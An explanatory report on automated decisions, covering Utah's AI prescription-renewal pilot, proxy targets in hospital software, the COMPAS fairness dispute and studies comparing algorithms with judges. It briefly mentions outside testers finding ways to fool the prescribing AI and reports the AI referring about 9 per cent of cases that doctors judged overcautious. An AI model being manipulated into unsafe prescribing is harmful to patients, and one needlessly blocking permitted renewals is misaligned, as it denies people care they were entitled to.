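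The list of eligible drugs covers common long-term treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* counts 192 of them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) puts the number at about 190 and says that the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion did not remove every drug for which lab tests matter. The original list included the diabetes drug metformin, for which the memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant, and the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone, for which it proposes requiring a recent blood test.

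### Whether doctors still check every renewal

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards. From then on, doctors check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. To end the first phase, Doctronic must both reach 250 patients and show that its system is consistently safe, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

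The AI has so far only made recommendations, despite headlines about autonomous prescribing. Doctors were still approving every prescription renewal in October 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported the same in July, when the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

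### The five-month results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of the pilot. Some accounts say that doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's recommendations to renew, and others say 97 per cent, because the figures cover different stages of review. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the 91 per cent is how often the first doctor agreed. In the remaining cases, that doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the recommendation. The 97 per cent counts every renewal that either doctor considered appropriate.

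For every 100 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought this was right | 19 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought this was overcautious | 9 |

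The 91 per cent is the better measure of agreement, because a second opinion sought only after an objection can raise the figure but not lower it. A second doctor might have objected to some of the 66 renewals that the first accepted.

Both figures have deeper weaknesses. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small and doesn't give the number of cases. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal from information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer and the chatbot didn't ask about it, the doctor could easily miss it too. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, Utah officials reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging evidence about how the AI weighs the facts it has, but it doesn't show that those facts were complete or that patients did well on the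 renewed drugs.

Utah has a little evidence about harm. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disputed case as at most minor to moderate. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to fool the system might exploit, though the system had a firm block on controlled drugs. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

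Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would amount to moving the threshold, which would eliminate some of the 9 overcautious referrals but might also lead the AI to approve more requests that a doctor would have stopped. State officials quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* welcomed the caution and were in no hurry to reduce it.

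### Mello's criticisms and the replies

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, thought the pilot deserved serious consideration but found several gaps in it. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises her commentary, which appeared in March 2026. Utah has since dealt with some of her objections better than others.

She considered the evidence before launch too thin. Doctronic had relied on its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 per cent of the time. The study didn't test renewals, and the Associated Press noted that nobody independent had reviewed it. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the AP that Utah should have demanded data on refills first. The state answers that the pilot exists to produce those data. That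 justifies a closely supervised trial, but it also means Bressman was right that Utah lacked the data at the start.

Mello also saw no plan for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's findings. But the state had promised in January to share findings, and it did so in May. It has also begun an outside evaluation.

Her concern about liability was well founded. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The agreement with the state left patients' right to sue intact, and Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance, but an injured patient who read the terms might have decided not to sue. In May the state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office's later slides list updated terms among the improvements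 to the pilot.

Doctors often use an expiring prescription to get a patient in for a check-up, and Mello warned that automatic renewals could remove that opportunity. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician, so these visits should become less frequent but not disappear. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes a product after it has been accepted, without the scrutiny it first faced. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs. Any change to the approved plan needs written permission, but the head of the AI office can give it after consulting the licensing division.

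### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only after it was made. Its chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told Associated Press that when he saw patients after six months, their circumstances had often changed. He gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding.

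The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it doesn't support the second, in which a patient may take the pills before a doctor sees the case.

Critics also wanted the AI to have access to patients' full medical records. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not whether the patient has a failing kidney or was told by a hospital to stop taking one of the drugs. The AI office acknowledged this in its May memorandum but recommended only encouraging patients to share their records or book a free video appointment. About 22 per cent of adults in Utah had no regular primary care provider, and a strict requirement might have excluded many of them. The office added that pharmacists and busy clinics already renew prescriptions with partial information.

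That comparison supports Doctronic less than it seems to because, as the office admitted, a pharmacist may know the patient, and a full record matters most in long-term illness. The office therefore proposed removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list and adding screening questions about bleeding before any renewal of three clot-preventing drugs. The state has since removed at least one drug.

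Utah is now extending the approach to first prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a pilot that began in October, in which an app from Nolla Health examines photographs of a patient's face and chooses among eight acne creams and gels. Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10 per cent each month. This time the company met the licensing board before the launch, and a doctor the board chose oversees the reviews.

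### How much each decision leaves to a person

The decisions in the table are ordered by how much is left to a person, from least to most. The order reflects common practice and could be different with a hurried doctor or an unusually careful recruiter.

| Decision | What the software does | What a person does | Can software refuse alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card or small loan | Approves or refuses most applications | Sets the policy and handles referred cases | Yes in the US; EU law restricts it |
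| Job application | Rejects on fixed requirements and ranks the rest | Reads the top of the list and chooses | Yes, and a low rank can have the same effect |
| Benefit claim | Calculates payments and flags suspicious claims | Investigates flagged claims | Yes under a fixed income rule, usually not on a fraud score |
| Insurance approval, including WISeR | Helps to approve clear requests | Signs refusals on medical grounds | Not under Medicare's rules |
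| Mortgage | Recommends approval or caution | Checks the documents and signs | A lender may treat "caution" as a refusal |
| Prescription renewal in Utah, October 2026 | Questions the patient and recommends | Approves every renewal | Only if it can't verify the patient or prescription |
| Release before trial | Calculates a risk score | Hears both sides and signs the order | No |

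## Choosing what to predict, and what each kind of error costs

A judge setting bail wants to know whether the accused will commit a crime if released. Nobody records every crime, so risk tools predict arrests instead. Arrest is their target, the measured outcome that an algorithm learns to predict. If a released defendant commits a burglary that the police never solve, the release counts as a success. Anyone comparing an algorithm with a judge or a loan officer should first check how closely the algorithm's target matches what the decision-maker wants.

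Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, set the two side by side for eight systems, including these five:

| System | What its users want to know | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, used for bail | How risky release would be | A new arrest within two years, or a missed court date |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in child protection | Whether someone is mistreating a child | A foster care placement, or several referrals, within two years |
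| Navigate, used by colleges | Whether a student will drop out | Varies by college, for example enrolment until next autumn |
| Upstart, used for loans | Whether an applicant is creditworthy | Repayment or future salary |
| ImpactPro, used in health care | How ill a patient will be | The cost of the patient's care |

These substitutes are all understandable, but some are better than others. Repayment is close to what a lender wants. Foster care placement depends partly on officials' decisions, so a model that predicts it well may be predicting officials' behavior as much as parents'. The worst substitutes are much less accurate for some groups than for others, because the errors then fall mostly on one group.

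### When spending stood in for sickness

Many American hospitals offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who should get a place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product, which Wang and colleagues identify as ImpactPro. The study used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

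The software scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, which covered age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital automatically nominated patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked family doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function. These differences arose because the software was designed to predict total medical spending, which it did almost equally well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, average spending the following year was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending was $1,801 a year lower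 for Black patients than for White patients.

Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including problems with transport, work and child care, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, a more accurate forecast of spending would not have helped, because the low spending was real.

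To estimate the effect on the programme, they replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. That figure overstates what better software could do, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year itself, which no algorithm could know in advance. Their other experiment is a better guide. They trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target, and tested them on patients whose records they had held back:

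| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the number of Black patients in the top group and made cost predictions modestly less accurate. The doctors' review had much less effect. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

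The manufacturer then repeated the hospital analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and confirmed the result. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

Even the improved target, a count of conditions, is a proxy. It treats mild and severe cases alike, and the sickest patients are not necessarily those whom extra nursing helps most. When the target is flawed, the inputs matter too. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same hospital problem to study how the choice of risk factors affects which patients are selected.

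### Seven objections, and a reply

Wang and colleagues think that problems like this one run through a whole class of systems. They use the name "predictive optimization" for machine learning that predicts something about a person's future so that an organisation can decide what to do with that person. From 387 reports, articles and web pages they collected 47 possible examples and examined the eight most consequential. They make seven objections:

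1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
2. The target differs from what the decision-maker wants.
3. The people in the training data differ from the people the system will judge.
4. Much of what happens to individuals is unpredictable, with or without machine learning.
5. Errors fall unevenly on different groups, and adjusting the algorithm can't cure the underlying cause.
6. A real chance to contest decisions costs so much that it eats up the promised savings.
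7. People change their behaviour to get a better score.

The least obvious objection is that an accurate prediction may not show which decision would help. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy problems need only a forecast, and give the example of taking an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't change the chance of rain, so knowing that chance is enough. Wang and colleagues found no case like this among the systems they examined. Two students may get the same score for their risk of dropping out, one because she is failing and the other because her family is moving to another city. Extra tutoring may keep the first student enrolled but will do nothing for the second.

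The target can also reflect past treatment. One hospital model predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where they did well. The prediction was accurate under the usual care, but using it to justify withholding that care would have been dangerous. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* calls cases like this self-defeating prophecies, since an accurate prediction of low risk can mislead the staff who decide whom to treat first. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) proposes judging such a system by what its introduction changes, rather than by its accuracy alone.

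Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that a system avoids all seven faults before anyone uses it. In their 2023 draft, they call the whole class "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they make a slightly different claim, that it fails on its own terms. They accept that the burden should be lighter where little is at stake, as with holiday adverts, and heavier where a single authority imposes something harmful, as with detention. They suggest simpler formulas, fixed eligibility categories, and lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard as alternatives.

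The evidence in "Against Predictive Optimization" is uneven. The paper covers eight systems chosen for their importance, and many of its 56 verdicts (seven objections to each system) rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, including all seven for Velogica, a life insurance system. The paper attributes this partly to developers' secrecy, which is fair, but those verdicts remain unproven.

The main reply is that people have many of the same faults. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) collects examples from American courts. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges had a pretrial release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the least lenient fifth. Judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6 per cent longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win. Judges also rely on arrest records, and they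 never find out what the people they jailed would have done if released.

Ludwig and Mullainathan, who helped build a bail tool for New York, blame most failures of algorithms on poor construction. One common mistake is what they call omitted payoff bias, in which a tool predicts one outcome and its users forget the others that matter. A forecast of reoffending suits a bail hearing fairly well, because bail law is mostly about risk. It suits sentencing much less, since a sentence also depends on guilt, remorse and what people think the crime deserves.

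The hospital case supports them. Changing the target removed most of the disparity without any new statistical method, and retraining several thousand doctors would have taken much longer. Bail is harder to fix because nobody has a better record of crime to use instead of arrests. Judges have faults, but any particular tool still has to outperform them in a fair test.

### Deriving the threshold

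Even with a perfect target, someone must decide where to draw the line. Suppose that a repaid loan earns a bank G, a default loses it L, and an applicant's chance of default is q. The bank's expected profit from lending is

(1 − q) × G − q × L

This is above zero when G is greater than q × (G + L), so the bank should lend when

q < G / (G + L)

If G is £1,000 and L is £9,000, the threshold is 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or 10 per cent. If the bank can repossess a car and so loses only £4,000, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. Here are three applicants under both assumptions:

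| Chance of default | Expected profit if a default loses £9,000 | Expected profit if a default loses £4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | £200, so lend | £600, so lend |
| 14% | −£400, so refuse | £300, so lend |
| 25% | −£1,500, so refuse | −£250, so refuse |

The middle applicant gets a loan in one case and not in the other, although her score is 14 per cent in both.

The formula works only if the scores match actual default rates, so that about 14 in every 100 applicants with a score of 14 per cent default. It also assumes that the bank has enough money for every worthwhile loan. The hospital programme had limited places, so its cut-off depended on how many patients the nurses could look after.

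So far the formula counts only the bank's gains and losses. A public lender might add £500 for the benefit to a borrower who repays. The threshold then becomes 1,500 ÷ 10,500, or 14.3 per cent, and the middle applicant just qualifies. Defaults also hurt borrowers, and counting that harm lowers the threshold again.

Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error and increases the other. *Humble Machines* (2022) illustrates this with a system that decides whom to trust. As its designers treat trusting the wrong person as a more serious error, the system turns away more people who deserved trust. In American courts, according to Ludwig and Mullainathan, the company or team that built the tool sometimes makes this choice alone. That is strange, because the choice is about how much liberty to trade for how much safety, and skill in statistics doesn't qualify anyone to make it.

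### Dhar's map of decisions

The threshold settles a single case. To decide whether to automate a whole category of decisions, Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, proposed a map in *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (2016). Each category is placed by its predictability on the horizontal axis and the cost of an error on the vertical axis. He argues that predictability alone is a poor guide because the consequences of a mistake matter at least as much. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes an upward-sloping line on the map that separates tasks suitable for automation from tasks that need human oversight.

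A little algebra shows why the line slopes upwards. Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017) takes an algorithm that is right with probability a, earns r when it is right and loses p when it is wrong. Using it pays if

a / (1 − a) > p / r

This is the bank's rule in different notation. If an error does as much harm as a correct decision does good, the algorithm must be right more than half the time. If the harm is 99 times the good, it must be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

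Five decisions described earlier fall roughly as follows on such a map, though better data could change any of these placements.

| Decision | Predictability | Cost of an error | Which side of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which advert to show | Low for any one user | A fraction of a penny | Automate |
| Whether to block a card payment | Fairly high | The payment, or an annoyed customer | Automate, and ask the customer in doubtful cases |
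| How a driverless taxi moves | High on familiar streets, lower at roadworks | A dent, an injury or a death | Automate on some roads only |
| Whether to renew a prescription | Fairly high for a stable patient | Usually small, occasionally grave | Close to the line |
| Whether to release someone before trial | Low to moderate | Weeks in jail, or a new crime | Keep with a judge |

Adverts show why the second dimension matters, because software is usually wrong about whether a particular person will click, but the mistakes hardly matter. A decision's position on the map can also change when technology, data or regulations change, as the NYU Center for Data Science points out in its account of the map. Driving has moved a long way. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* still describes it as a task whose remaining errors make full automation impractical, but Waymo's taxis already work without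 a driver.

The map is useful for a first sorting, but it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose one system makes a £1 mistake once in every ten decisions, and another makes a £1 million mistake once in every ten million. Both cost an average of 10p per decision. But after a million decisions, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the second system has never failed, in which case its owner would place it in the safest corner of the map. The average also does not show whether a company could absorb a single loss or would be ruined by it.

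Some harms don't appear on the map because they emerge late or fall on someone else. Robohub gives the example of YouTube, where advertisers learned only later that their adverts had been running beside hate videos. A decision can also look highly predictable because the designers chose an easy target. The hospital software predicted spending accurately, so it would have scored well on predictability even while it was failing sick patients.

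The single scale of harm also combines two kinds of error that hurt different people. Releasing a dangerous defendant harms his next victim, while jailing a harmless one harms him and his family. If one kind of error falls mainly on one group, its members may be badly harmed even when the average harm is low.

### The COMPAS dispute

This was the issue in a long argument over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Its data gave these results:

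| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those with no new arrest, share labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share labelled lower risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the tool biased because of the two middle rows. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were about twice as likely as White defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, White defendants were more likely to have been labelled lower risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, pointed to the last row in reply. Black and White defendants labelled higher risk were rearrested at nearly the same rate, so a judge had no reason to read the label differently for a Black defendant.

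Both sides had their sums right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why the two results go together, with an identity that holds for any group and any method of sorting people into high and low risk:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who go on to a new arrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who go on to a new arrest.
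- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had labelled low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool had labelled high risk.

The identity comes from counting the false alarms in two ways. In a group of N people, the tool correctly labels N × p × (1 − FNR) people as high risk. For each of them, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV people with the same label but no new arrest. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false alarms, and dividing that number by the N × (1 − p) people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate.

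Now take two groups of 1,000 people and a tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both. Only the base rates differ:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of future arrests in each. But among people who will not be arrested, those in the first group are more than twice as likely to get the label.

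### What the identity rules out, and what it leaves open

If two groups have different base rates and the tool makes mistakes, then its positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate cannot all be equal across the groups. The same limit applies to judges and to better software that still makes mistakes. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that a closely related conflict applies to any imperfect method of prediction, human or algorithmic.

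Greater accuracy reduces the conflict. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates in the two groups would be 10 and about 4 per cent, and the gap between them would shrink from 23 percentage points to 6. Tools that predict crime are far less accurate than that, so courts must accept something closer to the larger gap or choose another measure to give up.

If a court required a false positive rate of 17 per cent in both groups and kept the PPV at 0.6, the tool could identify only about 129 of the 500 people in the first group who go on to a new arrest, and would miss the other 74 per cent. A court could instead set a higher threshold for the group with the higher base rate, but two defendants with the same estimated risk could then get different labels because of their group.

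Not every disparity follows from the theorem. A tool can fail even on the measure its makers favour, and better construction can fix that kind of error. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool with nine inputs, is miscalibrated by race in Kentucky. White defendants have the higher crime rate at some scores, and Black defendants do at others.

The base rates count arrests, so they may not reflect behaviour accurately. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, some of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent reflects policing, and a label that is equally reliable for arrests may be less reliable for crimes. This problem, which the hospital software also had, weakens Northpointe's defence more than the arithmetic does. It also affects ProPublica's false positive rates, which rely on the same arrest records.

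Which measure to equalise depends largely on what the label leads to. If it sends people to jail, a false positive takes away someone's liberty and perhaps their job, which is a strong reason to care about who gets the false positives. If it leads to a text message about the court date, a false positive does almost no harm, and the main concern is people who needed a reminder and didn't get one. Wang and colleagues argue for helping defendants get to court instead of punishing them for a predicted absence. The identity would still hold, but most of the errors would do much less harm to the people who suffer them.

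## Testing whether the algorithm decides better than people

Even with a sensible target and a well-chosen threshold, an algorithm can decide worse than the judge or loan officer it would replace. Researchers started testing formulas against experts in the 1920s, and the formulas nearly always did at least as well. Most of those tests ignored the fact that nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done if released, or whether refused applicants would have repaid their loans. Economists have since found ways around this problem.

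### Meehl's comparison

Three prison psychiatrists predicted how the men in Burgess's 1928 study of parole scores would do on parole. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the scores at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. They also left a sizeable share of the cases undecided.

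In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies to compare two ways of combining facts about a person into a prediction. With the clinical method, an expert thinks the case over, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. With the statistical method, a formula or table produces the prediction, so two people who apply it to the same facts get the same answer.

In a 1943 study by Sarbin, for example, college counsellors predicted new students' grades. The formula used only an aptitude test and the student's school grades. The counsellors had both of those, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview. They did about as well as the formula for women and worse for men. In all of Meehl's studies the formula was at least as accurate as the experts. (He had scored one study for the experts, but a later check of its statistics made it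 a draw.)

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared formulas with experts across 136 studies. The experts included doctors, psychologists and parole boards, and the outcomes they predicted ranged from recovery from cancer to business failure. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the expert in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. The threshold for a clear difference was roughly the gap between getting 50 and 60 per cent of predictions right. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate.

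Experts often matched the formula but rarely beat it. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because it usually costs less. They add that the experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never less. The eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common, and the experts' training and experience made little difference.

### Why consistency explains much of the result

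People who know more predict no better, partly because they give the facts the wrong weights and partly because they don't apply their own weights consistently. Lewis Goldberg isolated the effect of this inconsistency in a 1970 study.

Goldberg had 29 clinicians use the results of a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's judgements, without using the patients' real diagnoses. Each formula copied one clinician's habits, including the mistakes. Yet when Goldberg checked the formulas against the diagnoses, every one was more accurate than the clinician it copied. The gain was small, but 15 studies of other tasks have found the same thing.

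Some algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose an expert's judgement J is the sum of a rule M, which the expert applies to the facts, and an error e that varies from case to case with mood, tiredness or the order of the files. If e has nothing to do with the rule or with the outcome Y, then

corr(J, Y) = corr(M, Y) × √(share of the variation in J that comes from M)

If the rule alone has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, and 80 per cent of the variation in the expert's judgements comes from the rule, the expert's correlation is 0.45. If only half the variation comes from the rule, it falls to 0.35. A formula that copies the rule keeps a correlation of 0.50.

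The assumption about e matters because an expert may have a good reason to depart from the usual rule. Meehl's example is a formula that gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast should ignore the formula.

Grove and Meehl accept the example but doubt that many real cases resemble it. Where the expert and the formula agree, they are equally accurate, so any difference must come from the cases where they disagree. If experts were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate overall, and they aren't. This argument is sound for experts' departures from the formula as a whole, but a few well-founded departures may still be hidden among many careless ones. Grove and Meehl admit that they knew of no study that had separated the two.

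### The outcomes nobody sees

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) says it is hard to judge how far these older results can be trusted. A study of hiring, for instance, might include only the people who were hired, because no one else's job performance could be measured. This problem is called selective labels: the data show outcomes only for the cases that earlier decision-makers selected, and they may have selected them for reasons the data don't record.

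Suppose 100 defendants have identical case files. A judge releases the 40 whose families have come to court and jails the other 60. Of those released, 4 miss their next court date. The files don't record whether families came, so an algorithm trained on the files and outcomes gives all 100 a 10 per cent risk of missing court. The true risk for the 60 in jail might be 30 per cent. The algorithm would recommend releasing them, and the historical data would not reveal the error because it doesn't show what they would have done if released.

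Researchers can use past records to test an algorithm's decisions only where it would have been stricter than the person who decided. If an algorithm would jail someone whom the judge released, the court's records show what jailing that person would have prevented. If it would release someone whom the judge jailed, no record shows what that person would have done if released. Likewise, lenders can see what they would have saved by refusing a past borrower, but not what they would have earned from someone they turned away.

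### A lenient judge and a strict one

Kleinberg and colleagues worked around the problem by comparing judges who differ in strictness. In an invented example, two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict one 80. From the lenient judge's 90, the algorithm picks out the ten with the highest predicted risk. According to the records, six of those ten missed court.

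| Who decides | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 15 |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm detains ten more | 80 | 12 |

The strict judge and the algorithm each jail ten more people than the lenient judge. This prevents three missed court dates under the strict judge and six under the algorithm. If three of those six were among the five people the algorithm ranked riskiest, it could have matched the strict judge by jailing five extra people instead of ten. The comparison doesn't require guessing what people jailed by the lenient judge would have done, because the algorithm changes decisions only for people that judge released.

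The comparison depends on three conditions. The two judges must receive the same mix of defendants. The lenient judge must not be unusually good at choosing the first ten to jail, since that would leave the algorithm an easier group to work with. And the algorithm must have learned from other cases, so that it isn't tested on outcomes it has already seen.

Differences between judges also help an algorithm to learn. If every judge jailed the same people, there would be no data on how defendants like them behave when released. Cowgill (2020) makes this point in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, using a model and evidence from CV screening. An algorithm can remove a bias in its training data only if the human decisions were noisy enough to let through some of the people the bias usually excluded. Otherwise, it copies the bias or makes it worse.

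### Bail in New York

The real study used 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Kleinberg and colleagues set some cases aside for a final check, trained the algorithm on about 444,000 and tested it on about 111,000 others. The algorithm used the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race. Its method, gradient-boosted trees, builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. It predicted failure to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk.

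Judges released 73.6 per cent of the defendants, and 15.2 per cent of those released missed court. They also released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1 per cent. Of those released from this group, 56.3 per cent missed court and 62.7 per cent were arrested for another crime, which suggests that the judges had not picked out the safe ones.

The judges might have been willing to accept high risks, and comparing lenient judges with stricter ones helps to test this. Because the judge who hears a case in New York depends mostly on who is working that day, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges within the same courthouse, month and day of the week. They sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group detained more defendants than the most lenient group. If judges ranked defendants as the algorithm did, all of these extra detainees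 would have come from the riskiest 12 per cent, but only about a third did.

The stricter judges jailed an extra 13 per cent of defendants compared with the most lenient group, and cut missed court dates by 18.7 per cent. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only an extra 6.3 per cent. This is the most convincing result in the study because it rests on what released defendants actually did.

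Kleinberg and colleagues also found Goldberg's effect. They trained a second algorithm to imitate the judges, then had it release first the defendants whom judges were most likely to release. It did much better than the real judges. The judges had seen things missing from the data, such as a defendant's manner and clothes, which on balance seem to have misled them.

### The policy simulation

The best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm makes all the decisions and so releases some of the people whom judges jailed. Because no one could observe how those people would have behaved if released, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) assumed they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. They estimate that crime could fall by up to 24.7 per cent at the same jailing rate, or that jailing could fall by up to 41.9 per cent at the same crime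 rate.

"Crime" here means missing a court date. Out of every 1,000 defendants, judges jailed about 264 and released the rest, of whom about 112 missed court. The simulation implies that the algorithm could reduce the number who missed court to about 84 while jailing as many people as the judges did, or reduce the number jailed to about 153 without any more people missing court.

Judges may have had other aims, so the 2017 paper also checks the algorithm's results against some of those. Under the algorithm's decisions, rearrests fell too, including those for violent crimes, and it was possible to reduce the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail at the same time. In a second data set of 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large counties, the gains were smaller, at 18.8 per cent less crime or 24.5 per cent less jailing. Logistic regression, a much older method, also did better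 than the New York judges, and machine learning increased the gain by about a quarter.

The weak point is the assumption that the people in jail would have missed court as often as their released counterparts. If judges jailed some of them for good reasons that the records omit, they would have missed court more often. Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the calculation with fairly extreme assumptions of this kind and got broadly similar results. The gain is therefore probably not entirely an illusion, though the exact percentages are less reliable.

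A simulation also can't show how people would respond to a new system. This one gives the algorithm complete control, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to use it as an aid that judges could ignore, so actual decisions may be quite different from the simulated ones. The simulation also leaves out changes that might follow, such as police charging people differently once they know how the score works. The percentages are best read as an upper estimate of what better ranking could achieve.

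### A randomised experiment with car loans

A lender can avoid much of this guesswork by running both systems at once. *Rise of the Machines: The Impact of Automated Underwriting* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies a large American company that did so. The company buys car loans from dealers, mostly loans to customers with poor credit. The dealer sends a customer's application to several lenders, and an underwriter at each decides whether to bid for the loan and at what interest rate. The dealer takes the best offer.

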